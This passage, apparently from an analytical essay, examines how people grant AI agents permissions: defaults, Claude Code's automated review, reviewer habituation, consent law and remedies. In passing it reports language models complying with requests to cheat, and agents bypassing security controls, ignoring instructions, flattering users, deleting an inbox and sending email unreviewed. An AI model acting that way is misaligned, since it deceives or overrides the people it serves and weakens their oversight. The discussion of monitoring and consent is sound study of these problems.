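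Most people instruct agents by typing, so written instructions are probably a closer parallel than the dial. When 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, they classified about 25% of the instructions as asking for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Independent raters classified 40% that way. People did not request detectably more cheating from a machine than from another person. In a further experiment on taxes, they requested slightly more from machines, intending them to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

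Human agents often refused requests for full cheating even when refusing cost them money, while the language models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually complied. These are older models, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current systems. The findings about how people give instructions should stay relevant longer, although the stakes were only a few cents.

After both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues therefore suggest that the default should be not to delegate. This might work for a short, somewhat tedious task, but probably wouldn't for work that people use agents to avoid.

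### A default that many users had already left

The clearest recent change in an agent's default is Anthropic's switch to automated review. Anthropic made the switch on 14 August 2026 for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and scheduled it for most of its Claude apps in late October.

Users who had never chosen a default moved to the new one automatically and received a notice in the product. Those who had chosen a different one might see one prompt asking if they wanted to switch, and pinned defaults didn't change. The change mostly affected people who had expressed no preference, so if they kept automated review, that wouldn't show that they preferred it.

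Many people had loosened Claude Code's permissions before August, so people don't simply stay with defaults. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing the agent to run certain shell commands without asking. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic also reports that 62% had either bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. Because the 25% counts sessions rather than users, a minority of heavy users could account for much of it.

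These figures are consistent with defaults being powerful, because keeping this one meant answering another prompt every few minutes, so changing the setting was easier over a working day. Present bias and a reasonable wish to save time could each lead people to do this. Automated review requires far less of users, so they are likely to keep it more often, whether or not it suits them.

Many of the rules were also broader than they look. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts a program such as Python. The second kind is nearly as permissive as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. If both figures are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule allowed practically anything.

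Some of these users probably understood this and accepted the risk, perhaps because they were working in an isolated environment. Others may have read "allow Python" as permission to use one familiar tool. The two groups can't be told apart from the settings data. These users' choices also differ sharply from those in Yan's experiment, where people chose "allow" for only 7% of rules, but Yan's participants had no software background and wrote their rules before seeing any prompts.

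When automated review is on, Claude Code ignores the broadest of these rules because they would let commands skip the review. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again in other modes. The new default is therefore looser than the old one for people who had answered every prompt, but stricter for many who had already given the agent broad permissions.

The effect of the default would be hard to measure by comparing behaviour before and after August. A week before the switch, Anthropic stopped charging for the extra text that automated review processes, which gave people another reason to use it. Enterprise customers kept the old default for longer, but they are an imperfect comparison group because their administrators often choose the settings for everyone. The October update doesn't include the number of people who kept automated review.

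No published field experiment appears to have randomly assigned users of an AI agent to different permission defaults and recorded what they then allowed. A company could easily run one by setting either prompts or automated review as the default for new users and explaining both options in the same words. Until then, evidence about agent defaults has to come from similar choices.

### Opt-out rates when sharing is the default

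The largest set of figures comes from website owners. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026 for signals telling AI companies not to use a site for training. These signals usually sit in a small file that web crawlers read, and the company that provides the site's software often writes that file.

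Where the software included an opt-out by default, 60% to 95% of a provider's sites had one, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to switch it on. Owners' preferences are unlikely to differ that much between providers, so many owners in both groups had probably never made a decision. On the Czech list, provider defaults accounted for 78% of all opt-outs.

The default here favours protection, which shows that inertia doesn't always lead people to share more. But Lawenda did not assign sites to providers at random, and an online shop on one platform may have different concerns from a photographer's site on another. Setting up a website is also not much like working with an agent all day. A site owner can ignore a crawler file for years, whereas a user who dislikes permission prompts keeps seeing them.

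Chatbots are a closer comparison, since many use conversations for training unless the user objects. According to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft let users opt out, while Google and Meta offered no clear way to do so. Anthropic used to train on conversations only if users opted in. Since 25 September 2025, it may use them unless the user turns the setting off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). That change would be a good test of the default if Anthropic published how many people shared their conversations before and after, but no AI company seems to have published its opt-out rate.

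Surveys give only rough substitutes. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), 14% of participants shown a training opt-out said they had used one in earlier conversations with a chatbot about their emotions, while 46% of those shown an option to delete a conversation said they had used that. So people do use privacy controls, at least when they understand them. Participants were also less willing to use a chatbot with the opt-out than with the deletion controls, partly because some didn't understand the opt-out and partly because it suggested a betrayal, since users could infer from it that the company might train on what they said.

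People may opt out more often when they are shown the choice. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), a small study that displayed privacy controls beside a chatbot, four students opted out of training and five kept the default of sharing. Most of the five gave no reason. One had said "I would opt out of this" but decided to keep sharing after reading a description similar to ChatGPT's own. The description may have informed the student or merely reassured them, and a single case can't show which is more common.

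Many users don't know that they can opt out of having their data used for training. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. In mid-2024, only 14.1% knew that they could opt out, and 76.5% were unsure. A low opt-out rate would therefore be weak evidence that people were content with sharing their data. Awareness may have risen since then.

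What people want may differ widely from what a default records. noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, in which 7% wanted Meta to train AI on their personal data and only about 40% remembered seeing the company's notice about it. noyb, a campaign group, commissioned the survey while preparing possible legal action against Meta. Not wanting something is also weaker than objecting to it, and the survey doesn't report how many people objected. But someone who never saw the notice can't have agreed by staying silent, and neither can a user who doesn't notice that an agent's permission settings have changed.

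## Whether experience corrects misjudgement

A common reply to findings of bias is that people learn from experience. Many participants in the experiments on delegation used an unfamiliar assistant once, had nothing of their own at stake, and never saw the consequences of their choices. Someone who has used an agent for months may know which settings matter and where the agent tends to go wrong. If people delegate reasonably, their judgement should improve as they gain this experience. The behavioural economists expect little improvement.

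### More auto-approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the most data on how people's supervision changes with experience. It compares Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025 by how many sessions they have had. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

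Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and seldom needs to interrupt, whereas someone using auto-approve has to step in while the agent is working. The extra trust may also have been warranted. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

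The same figures could reflect growing complacency. Users may have tired of approval prompts and stopped checking, and may now interrupt more because unchecked work goes wrong more often. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks. If their work goes wrong nearly twice as often as a newcomer's, then interrupting 9% of turns instead of 5% means they catch about the same share of problems.

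Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). They can often see such problems on the screen, so these interruptions reveal little about whether they would catch an agent reading files it didn't need. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched their agents work, which also doesn't fit the idea of active monitoring well. Some relied on cues such as an unusually long run. However, the developers tended to assign small tasks, so they had less to watch.

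Another problem is that the users who stay differ from those who leave. Someone who signed up after 19 September would have had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the publication date. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom 20 always use auto-approve and 80 never do. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the others do, the share of auto-approve users rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

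Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, offers a hint of such a difference. When a session ran into trouble, people whom Claude rated as novices at the task abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. People who give up when things go wrong are probably less likely to reach 750 sessions, but abandoning a session isn't the same as leaving the product, and a novice at one task may have used the agent for months.

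### Following the same reviewers

Tracking individuals over time avoids much of this problem. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone must accept before they are added to the software. Over about seven months, the reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Slightly more than half of the reviewers approved a larger share in the later half, while 28% approved a smaller share.

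In the same projects, the approval rate for agents' code rose while the rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers didn't just become more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews.

But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers would find fewer faults to comment on. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. Planting known defects in early and late reviews would help distinguish habituation from better code, because habituated reviewers would miss more of the later defects.

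Older research gives some reason to suspect complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of human-factors studies, reports that both novices and experts become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust a system over time even though they recognised its faults. That trust could be sensible, since an imperfect tool can still be reliable enough for the job.

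### What people need in order to learn

To learn from a mistake, a person has to notice it, preferably while they still remember the decision behind it, and trace it back to that decision. This is usually possible when an agent books a hotel for the wrong week, but rarely when it looks through old medical letters it didn't need.

Rare failures are hard to learn from even when they are obvious. Suppose that broad access causes a serious problem in one task out of 1,000, and that each problem takes 40 hours to fix. That is an average of 2.4 minutes per task, so a one-minute precaution that prevents the problem is worthwhile. But a user who skips the precaution has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of completing 200 tasks without a problem. Most such users would therefore have reason to conclude from their own experience that the precaution is a waste of time.

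If users noticed only one problem in five, about 96% would have seen no problems after 200 tasks. A clean record is evidence of safety only to the extent that the user would have noticed a failure. Satisfaction can mislead people too. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Sharma and colleagues in which users gave favourable ratings to conversations with Claude where their beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality.

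In an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants completed two rounds of three short programming tasks with a coding agent. In each round, one task contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, revealing any errors the checks had missed.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They did some checking of their own in about 92% of these tasks in both rounds, but their checks exposed the defect more often in the second round (57%, up from 42%). Everyone received feedback, so practice may account for some of the improvement. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap in the questions, a warning people don't get in ordinary work.

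The feedback barely lowered participants' confidence on tasks with hidden defects, which averaged 4.17 out of 5 before it and 4.09 after. Across both rounds, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of cases where they left the defect unfixed. After the feedback, they were better at finding defects but not much better at telling when they had missed one.

Extra vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visibly failed task, but only 1 of 11 when one successful task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits with the decline in testers' refusals during a single session.

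Fixing hidden defects was related to skill in the programming language, but not detectably to experience with agents. Beginners fixed about 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Anthropic's study of expertise found a similar pattern in sessions that ran into trouble. Experts in the task reached a verified success in 15% of these sessions, compared with 4% for novices. For a traveller, knowing how fare rules work may therefore be more useful than months of practice with an AI booking agent.

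### What experienced users remember

Even when users notice a failure, they may not remember it when they next delegate. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, researchers at Microsoft and Georgia Tech sorted failures described on Reddit into 23 kinds, such as ignoring an instruction or bypassing a security control. They then surveyed 73 frequent users of agents. When first asked to describe a time an agent had failed to meet their expectations, only 36 gave a specific example that counted as a delegation failure.

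Each participant then read descriptions of five kinds of failure, with an example of each, and said whether they had experienced it. Every kind had happened to at least one participant, but only 14 had come up in the unprompted accounts. How often people recalled a kind of failure unprompted was almost unrelated to how many reported experiencing it (a rank correlation of −0.06, where 0 means no relationship). For example, 13 of 16 people said they had seen an agent flatter or apologise excessively, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

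The missing kinds of failure aren't good evidence that people forgot them, because the researchers asked for only one incident and people probably chose a striking one. But the result suggests that the failures people recall are a poor guide to the ones they commonly meet. A user who sets an agent's limits based on remembered failures may guard against one dramatic incident and overlook everyday problems.

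Participants also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and noticeability). They rated bypassing security controls and exposing information as the most severe. Only 5 of 17 people said they had experienced the first, and 1 of 14 the second. These figures could be low because such failures are rare or because people don't notice them. The noticeability ratings are opinions, and participants may have assumed that a hidden failure must be serious. If they are right, people learn less from experience about the more serious failures.

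People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe than people who only considered it plausible, and were more willing to delegate again. Some had probably found the problem manageable and sensibly corrected an exaggerated fear. Others may have experienced only a mild version of the failure. Because the researchers recruited frequent users, they would also have missed people who had given up on agents after a bad experience.

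People who had experienced a failure more often proposed changing their instructions or checking the agent's work, while those who had only imagined one more often proposed changing the agent's permissions. This could mean that experience steers people towards a weaker safeguard, since an instruction doesn't change what the software allows, as Summer Yue discovered with her inbox. But the two groups were often judging different failures. Many people had experienced flattery, for instance, which no permission setting would prevent.

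### Regret over an email they had asked for

Some failures are visible immediately. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, including comparing internship offers and writing to a professor. The students were familiar with chatbots but had little or no experience with agents. The files were invented, and the email went to a test account.

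The email task required students to have the agent draft and send a message, which it did without showing them a preview. All 20 raised this as a concern. On a five-point scale, they rated their wish for the agent to ask first at 4.65 for this task, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the others. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without further approval.

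It is less clear whether the agent exceeded its authority, because the task included sending the email. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still wanted a safeguard that would let a person review it first. This suggests that some students misjudged their own wishes, and realised only after the email was sent that they wanted to decide separately whether to send it. In another task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file, even though they had asked for the schedule.

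The evidence for regret is weaker than the name suggests. The researchers inferred it partly from answers to a question about the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invited complaints. Students also rated the email task least successful (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others), so some of their unease may have been about the result.

A student who regrets letting an agent send an email unseen can ask for a draft next time. This error is easy to learn from because the student can see the sent message and knows which instruction led to it. Pochampally and colleagues didn't test whether students would change their instructions or whether their regret would fade with experience.

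### Why experience favours broader access

Experience can also lead people to tighten an agent's limits. In the interviews, developers based the limits they set on failures they had met or could imagine. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another said that working completely hands-off had taught them a "hard lesson". But users are much more likely to get such feedback about some errors than others.

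| Error in delegating the trip | What the traveller is likely to notice | Is experience likely to correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a passport number the booking needs | The booking stops | Yes, quickly |
| Avoiding an agent that handles simple bookings well | Nothing, unless they try it | Yes, if they try it |
| Letting the agent email the organisers without a preview | The sent message | Yes, but after the fact |
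| Connecting a whole mailbox to find one email | Usually nothing | No |
| Leaving an account connected after the trip | Usually nothing | No |
| Skipping a precaution against a rare, costly mistake | Nothing, for most travellers | Only for the few it happens to |

Experience should therefore correct too little access faster than too much. Of the ten travellers whose errors cancelled out, five had connected one account too few and five had connected one too many. The first five soon connect the missing account because the agent can't finish the booking without it. The other five notice nothing wrong and keep the extra account. The average error is now half an account too many, although nobody was biased towards granting access at the start. So excess access among long-time users would not by itself show present bias.

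## What this means for oversight that relies on user consent

Many long-time users have probably clicked "allow" to give agents more access than their tasks need. That click gives the agent permission to act, and in many products it is also the user's last chance to notice that something is wrong.

### Two jobs for one approval

Consent can make an act legitimate. The philosopher Heidi Hurd calls this "moral magic", because consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, applies the phrase to privacy law, where a person's consent lets a company use data it might otherwise have no right to use. Asking for consent also gives the user a chance to catch errors. A traveller who reads a booking prompt may see that the agent has picked the wrong week, and refuse.

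A user's approval can make an agent's action legitimate without catching errors, or the reverse. For example, a prompt might clearly show a non-refundable flight on 12 May, and the traveller might read and approve it, having forgotten that the conference is a week later. The purchase is legitimate, but the date is wrong. Alternatively, the traveller might notice the wrong date, correct it and approve the new booking without realising that the agent will also send a scan of their passport to the hotel. The traveller caught the error but never knowingly authorised sending the passport.

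Whether consent makes an agent's action legitimate depends on what the user understood and whether they were free to refuse. Success at catching errors depends only on how many bad actions are stopped, so another person or an automated system can do it, perhaps better than the user. In Anthropic's study, automated review stopped many more dangerous commands than the testers did. But while a reviewing model can judge whether the traveller has given an agent permission to read their letters from the clinic, it can't give that permission for them.

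When a company adds prompts to get clearer permission, each prompt may also become less useful for catching mistakes, because people stop reading them.

### What the law asks of consent and oversight

For consent to be legitimate under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and people must give it through an action such as ticking a box. Under many US privacy laws, a company can post a notice and treat anyone who keeps using the service or doesn't opt out as having agreed. Solove thinks both approaches fail, because inaction doesn't show agreement and nobody can properly consider all the requests that the European approach produces.

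European data protection authorities acknowledge this second problem in their guidelines, where they warn of "click fatigue" but leave companies to find a solution. The GDPR covers only personal data, so it doesn't settle whether a traveller authorised a purchase.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with catching errors. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable these people to remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names, which is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

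Awareness may not help much. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers who had just seen which errors they had missed were still almost as confident as before. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than awareness. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities may be exempt.

Article 14 doesn't require the user's consent, and the person overseeing a system may be an employee of the organisation that uses it. The article applies only to high-risk systems, which probably excludes an agent that books trips.

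These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws listed in Annex I.

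### When a consent requirement makes people better off

A consent requirement can leave people worse off. Abrardi, Cambini and Hoernig (2024), in *"I don't care about cookies!" data disclosure and time-inconsistent users*, model a company that earns money when people use its service and earns more by passing their data to third parties. Without a consent requirement, the company chooses the share of data to pass on, d. With one, each user chooses d, but restricting it takes effort. Accepting everything takes no effort, and refusing everything takes an amount C.

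Let x, between 0 and 1, be how much a person uses the service. Use is worth x(2 − x) to them, and the sharing later costs them cdx in lost privacy, where c measures how much sharing hurts. Present bias matters when they use the service, because they then count only a fraction β of the later cost. They choose x to maximise

x(2 − x) − βcdx, which gives x = 1 − βcd/2.

If β is close to 1, people use the service noticeably less when the company shares more, so a company that also earns from use has a reason to share less. If β is low, people hardly react, so the company can share everything.

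When users decide, they either refuse everything or accept everything. Sharing makes them use the service less, so further sharing harms them less, and a middle setting is never best. Naive users, who don't foresee their own bias, refuse if C is below c − c²/4. Sophisticated users will put up with slightly more effort to refuse, because they know they will use the service too much later.

The table applies these formulas to values that Abrardi and colleagues use for one of their graphs. In that example, c = 0.6, C = 0.2, and the company earns 40 per unit of use and 10 per unit of shared data. Welfare is the users' gain plus a tenth of the profit. At these values, refusing is easy enough that all users refuse when asked.

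| β | Share of data the company would pass on | Users' gain: company decides | Users' gain: users decide | Welfare: company decides | Welfare: users decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (mild bias) | 0% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 5.00 | 4.80 |
| 0.6 | 78% | 0.58 | 0.80 | 4.69 | 4.80 |
| 0.4 (strong bias) | 100% | 0.46 | 0.80 | 4.86 | 4.80 |

With mild bias, the consent requirement only wastes people's time, since the company would have shared nothing anyway. With strong bias, users gain a lot from being asked, but welfare falls because the company loses more than they gain. The middle row is the only one in which users gain and welfare also rises. The paper's introduction links gains for users to low bias, but its formal results agree with the table.

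All of this assumes that refusing is easy. If C were 1 instead of 0.2, everyone would accept. People with mild bias would then use the service less to protect themselves, and their gain would fall from 1.00 to 0.49. A company that controls the consent form can choose C. With these values, it would make refusing easy if β were above about 0.67 and hard if β were below that. People in the middle row, whom a consent requirement could have helped, would then accept everything and gain 0.48, less than the 0.58 they would have had without the requirement.

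The result changes if the company keeps little of the profit from shared data. It may then share less than would be best for society, and a consent requirement raises welfare only if users accept everything.

A default of no sharing, which takes no effort to keep, would produce welfare of 5.00 in all three rows. Abrardi and colleagues warn that when data are more valuable, this default also blocks sharing that would do more good than harm. A regulator can't easily set a different default for each company either, because it doesn't know enough about their profits.

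The model needs two changes before it fits agents. In the model, sharing only harms users, but wider access can help an agent do a better job, so a default of no access would deprive users of some benefit. The model also leaves out present bias at the moment of the click, when the effort of refusing is immediate and everything else comes later. If β applied at that moment too, naive users would refuse only if C were below β(c − c²/4). At β = 0.4, the most effort they would accept falls from 0.51 to about 0.20, so consent requirements would depend even more on refusal being easy.

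### Remedies that depend less on the click

If people approve too much, the remedy depends on why they do it. Reminding people of the risks does little if they already know them and are in a hurry. A delay also does little for people who don't know what to look for.

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost | When it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only for irreversible acts | Saves attention for a few decisions | Harm from actions that nobody flagged | People ration their attention sensibly |
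| Narrow or expiring access | Takes the data or power away from the agent | Failed tasks and repeated set-up | People grant too much, or can't foresee the agent's steps |
| Automated review | A second model blocks dangerous actions | Missed dangers and blocked work | Dangers appear only while the agent works |
| Predicted permissions | A model answers as the user did before | Repeats past mistakes | People's past choices were reasonable |
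| Cooling-off and undo | Moves or reverses the decision | Delay, and some acts can't be undone | Present bias drives the mistake |
| Duties that users can't waive | Holds the provider responsible whatever the user clicked | Enforcement, and fewer or dearer tools | People misjudge, or can't know what they are granting |

Prompts could be worth reading if they were reserved for irreversible actions. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous, and the product shows prompts for only the 50 that look riskiest, which include eight of the ten. About one prompt in six then concerns a dangerous action, compared with one in 100 if every action had a prompt. At ten seconds each, reading the prompts takes about eight minutes instead of nearly three hours. But the other two dangerous actions go ahead without the user's approval.

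For privacy, Solove similarly proposes only a notice for low risks, an active choice for higher risks, and a warning that slows people down for the highest. The hard part of applying this to agents is deciding which actions count as irreversible. Deleting a file obviously might, but so might reading one, even though it seems harmless and leaves the file unchanged, because nobody can take back what the agent has read and passed on.

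Narrow access works even if the user never reads a prompt. Expiring access also deals with connections people forget, since the traveller's airline session could end when they get home. But every renewal is another request. US law once required a customer's consent each time a company disclosed which video they had watched. After Netflix lobbied for a change, Congress allowed a single consent to cover two years of viewing. Solove cites the legal scholar William McGeveran's objection that people who agree once may not think of the particular videos they would rather keep private. People who connect a mailbox may likewise not think of the particular emails they would rather keep private.

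Whether people have to choose the limit themselves also matters. In an extension of the model by Abrardi and colleagues, the company offers a voluntary cap on future use. Naive users ignore it, while sophisticated users may accept it and become more willing to share data because they trust themselves more. Optional expiry dates for an agent's access would probably also appeal most to the people who need them least, which is a reason to make expiry the default. Asking users to write their own standing rules is not an obvious substitute, because people who wrote rules in Yan's study approved more overreach than people who had none.

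Automated review is the natural choice for dangers that appear only while the agent works, because it checks each action and doesn't get tired. It can't replace the user's permission, though, and the reviewer may miss the same dangers as the agent if the same company trained both.

A cooling-off period directly counters present bias. The traveller with β = 0.6 in the earlier example would choose narrow access if they set permissions the day before. But few people would accept that delay for a booking they need within the hour.

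An undo option helps with mistakes that people notice quickly. For example, a product could hold each email for ten minutes before sending it, which might have satisfied the students who regretted letting an agent send their professor an email they hadn't seen. Undo doesn't help with harms that nobody notices, or with a passport scan that another company has already stored.

### Predicting what the user would say

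Another way to reduce prompts is to have software answer them as the user would. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, the study in which people trained an imaginary assistant, also presents a model built to do this. It combines a language model, which reads a person's earlier decisions along with details such as their age and attitude to privacy, with a second system that looks for people who have made similar choices.

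Wu and colleagues tested the model on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants, using only the "always share" and "never share" answers. It predicted 85.1% correctly. Participants had chosen to share in 69% of these cases, so a program that always predicted sharing would have matched that percentage. Without any record of a person's earlier decisions, the model did slightly worse than such a program, at 66.9%. With decisions from one to four earlier requests, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

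The model's errors matter more than its average accuracy. It would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where participants had refused, or about 350 times in this test. Limiting it to high-confidence predictions raised accuracy to 94.4%, but these covered only 25.9% of decisions, so users would still have to make the other three quarters themselves.

The model also did worst with some of the most sensitive data. It was right every time about hobbies and interests, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details. Most people will share their hobbies, but they disagree about sharing payment details, so any one person's answer is harder to predict. When the model was wrong about payment details, it usually refused access that the person would have granted. That is safer than granting access the person would have refused, but it would stop a booking.

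A more basic problem is that Wu and colleagues scored the model against what people chose, and nearly all of their participants had shared something that the task didn't need. Predicting choices saves effort and does little harm if people made them carefully, but if they chose out of habit, the model repeats the habit automatically and removes the prompt at which they might have noticed it. The researchers also appear to have tested the model only on data that the tasks needed, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how it would handle requests for unnecessary data. They present it as a proof of concept and say that users would still need ways to correct it and to revoke permissions.

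### An agent that consents for the user

A user who lets software answer consent prompts is delegating to that software too. They have to choose how much it can decide, and they could misjudge that as well. Adding another agent to supervise that software would only repeat the problem.

Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, consider this kind of agent for privacy terms. They expect that most people still wouldn't want to read the terms even if courts stopped enforcing long, unread ones and companies replaced them with a few clear paragraphs. Instead, a person might answer a short interview about what they object to, much as patients record their end-of-life wishes on a standard form. An agent would then reject terms that conflict with the answers. CLAUDETTE, an earlier system trained on 50 consumer contracts, detected about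 80% of potentially unfair clauses.

An agent that can only refuse is fairly safe, since its worst mistake is usually to lose the person a service, but one that can also accept is riskier. Pasquale and Carter explain that US law lets electronic agents form binding contracts, and that under a model state law this holds even if nobody reviewed the terms. The agreement might therefore stand even if the agent made a mistake, and the person would have to try to recover the loss from the developer.

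The agent may also put a company's interests ahead of the user's. Companies that profit from data could develop lenient agents and promote them heavily, and app stores could rank stricter ones lower. A lenient agent might play down the risks of a contract, or collect data itself while claiming to need it to explain the terms. Pasquale and Carter suggest that governments license these agents, require them to put the user's interests first, or pay for public ones. The European Law Institute has proposed that suppliers disclose conflicts of interest, but people who don't read terms may not read the disclosures either.

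Even an agent that loyally follows its user's wishes wouldn't solve every problem. Someone might sensibly let a banking app track what they do in other apps in return for a small discount, but once enough customers agree, the bank learns far more than it paid for. Pasquale and Carter therefore suggest, as a starting point for discussion, that regulators require companies to pay people about two thirds of the value of their data. They describe consumer agents as second best to strong regulation, which they think is unlikely at the US federal level.

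Solove is more doubtful that software can make these choices. Refusing everything is easy to automate, but whether a particular risk is worth a particular benefit depends on the circumstances. Earlier attempts such as the "Do Not Track" browser setting faded away because websites didn't have to obey them, and websites may ignore an agent's refusal too. *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the privacy company Privado found that 87% of the US sites it checked ignored opt-out signals. Privado sells compliance software, so it has an interest in finding violations.

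The regress matters much less for catching errors than for legitimacy. An outside tester can measure how many dangerous actions a reviewer misses, and the user can rely on that result without judging each action, but testing can't substitute for the user's permission. A person who chooses an agent to consent for them has authorised what they understood it would accept, which may be only "anything reasonable". Relying on that permission is easier to defend for low-risk, reversible choices than for publishing the person's photographs or signing a loan.

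### Consent as a weak licence

The law could limit what consent permits instead of looking for a better way to obtain it. Solove argues that most privacy consent is a fiction, because people can't learn enough about thousands of uses of their data to meaningfully agree to them. He calls it "murky consent", somewhere between full agreement and none, and thinks it should give companies only a limited licence that courts and regulators can cancel.

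He argues that stricter consent procedures can backfire. When people click "accept" to get rid of a cookie banner, the company gains a record of express consent and may feel entitled to do more with the data. A company that relies on people's silence has a weaker claim and more reason to be careful. Logs full of approvals that users gave without reading could have the same effect with AI agents.

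Solove would attach four duties to murky consent. A company would have to obtain consent honestly and with care that matches the risk, avoid uses that people wouldn't reasonably expect, put the person's interests before its own, and avoid unreasonable risks to that person or to society. A breach would invalidate the consent.

Solove limits the argument to privacy, but the duties carry over to agents fairly well. A traveller who connects a mailbox for a booking would reasonably expect the agent to look for the registration email, and not to build a profile from emails about their health. A duty of loyalty would stop the provider from steering them to a hotel because the hotel pays it a commission. The traveller wouldn't need to foresee either problem or read a prompt about it, so the duties would help whether people misjudge what they delegate or can't know what it involves.

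Reasonable expectations are harder to identify for a new technology. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, people agreed less about what was acceptable when an agent did the sharing. Solove would have such questions settled case by case, and he wants companies to feel uncertain, "like walking a minefield". That might make them careful with data, but it might also make them add prompts to show what users expected, or withdraw useful features. The duties also depend on regulators who will enforce them, and Solove says existing laws with similar duties often go unenforced.

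### The case for leaving people alone

Some people know what they are giving up and want the trade. Solove mentions those who gladly exchange data for discounts, or let an app track their location for its benefits. He rejects having the government decide every use of data, because if people could choose only when they were well informed and unbiased, they would rarely be free to choose. The legal scholar Nancy Kim, whom he quotes, similarly argues that people's poor predictions about the future don't justify taking their decisions away.

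Many users of agents also want fewer interruptions, as Claude Code's users showed by bypassing its prompts. Making a developer confirm every deletion in a disposable copy of a project would waste their time and teach them to click without reading.

Restrictions can also keep useful tools from people who need them. Someone who struggles to type or to follow an airline's forms may gain much more from an agent with broad access than the average user does. A limit designed for the average user could leave them dependent on a relative who would see the same private messages. AI incident databases include cases such as an agent deleting an inbox, but not trips that people never managed to book, so a regulator that counts only incidents will tend to overlook these losses and restrict too much.

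The remedies differ in how much choice they take away, with a default that people can change taking away very little and a short delay somewhat more. Duties on providers mostly restrict the company. The traveller can still connect the whole mailbox, although the product may cost more or do less. Solove compares this with existing law, under which people may choose to become firefighters but can't agree to buy dangerously flammable products. Similarly, a user might be free to let an agent delete email unsupervised, but the provider couldn't use its terms to escape responsibility for an agent that ignores an order to stop.

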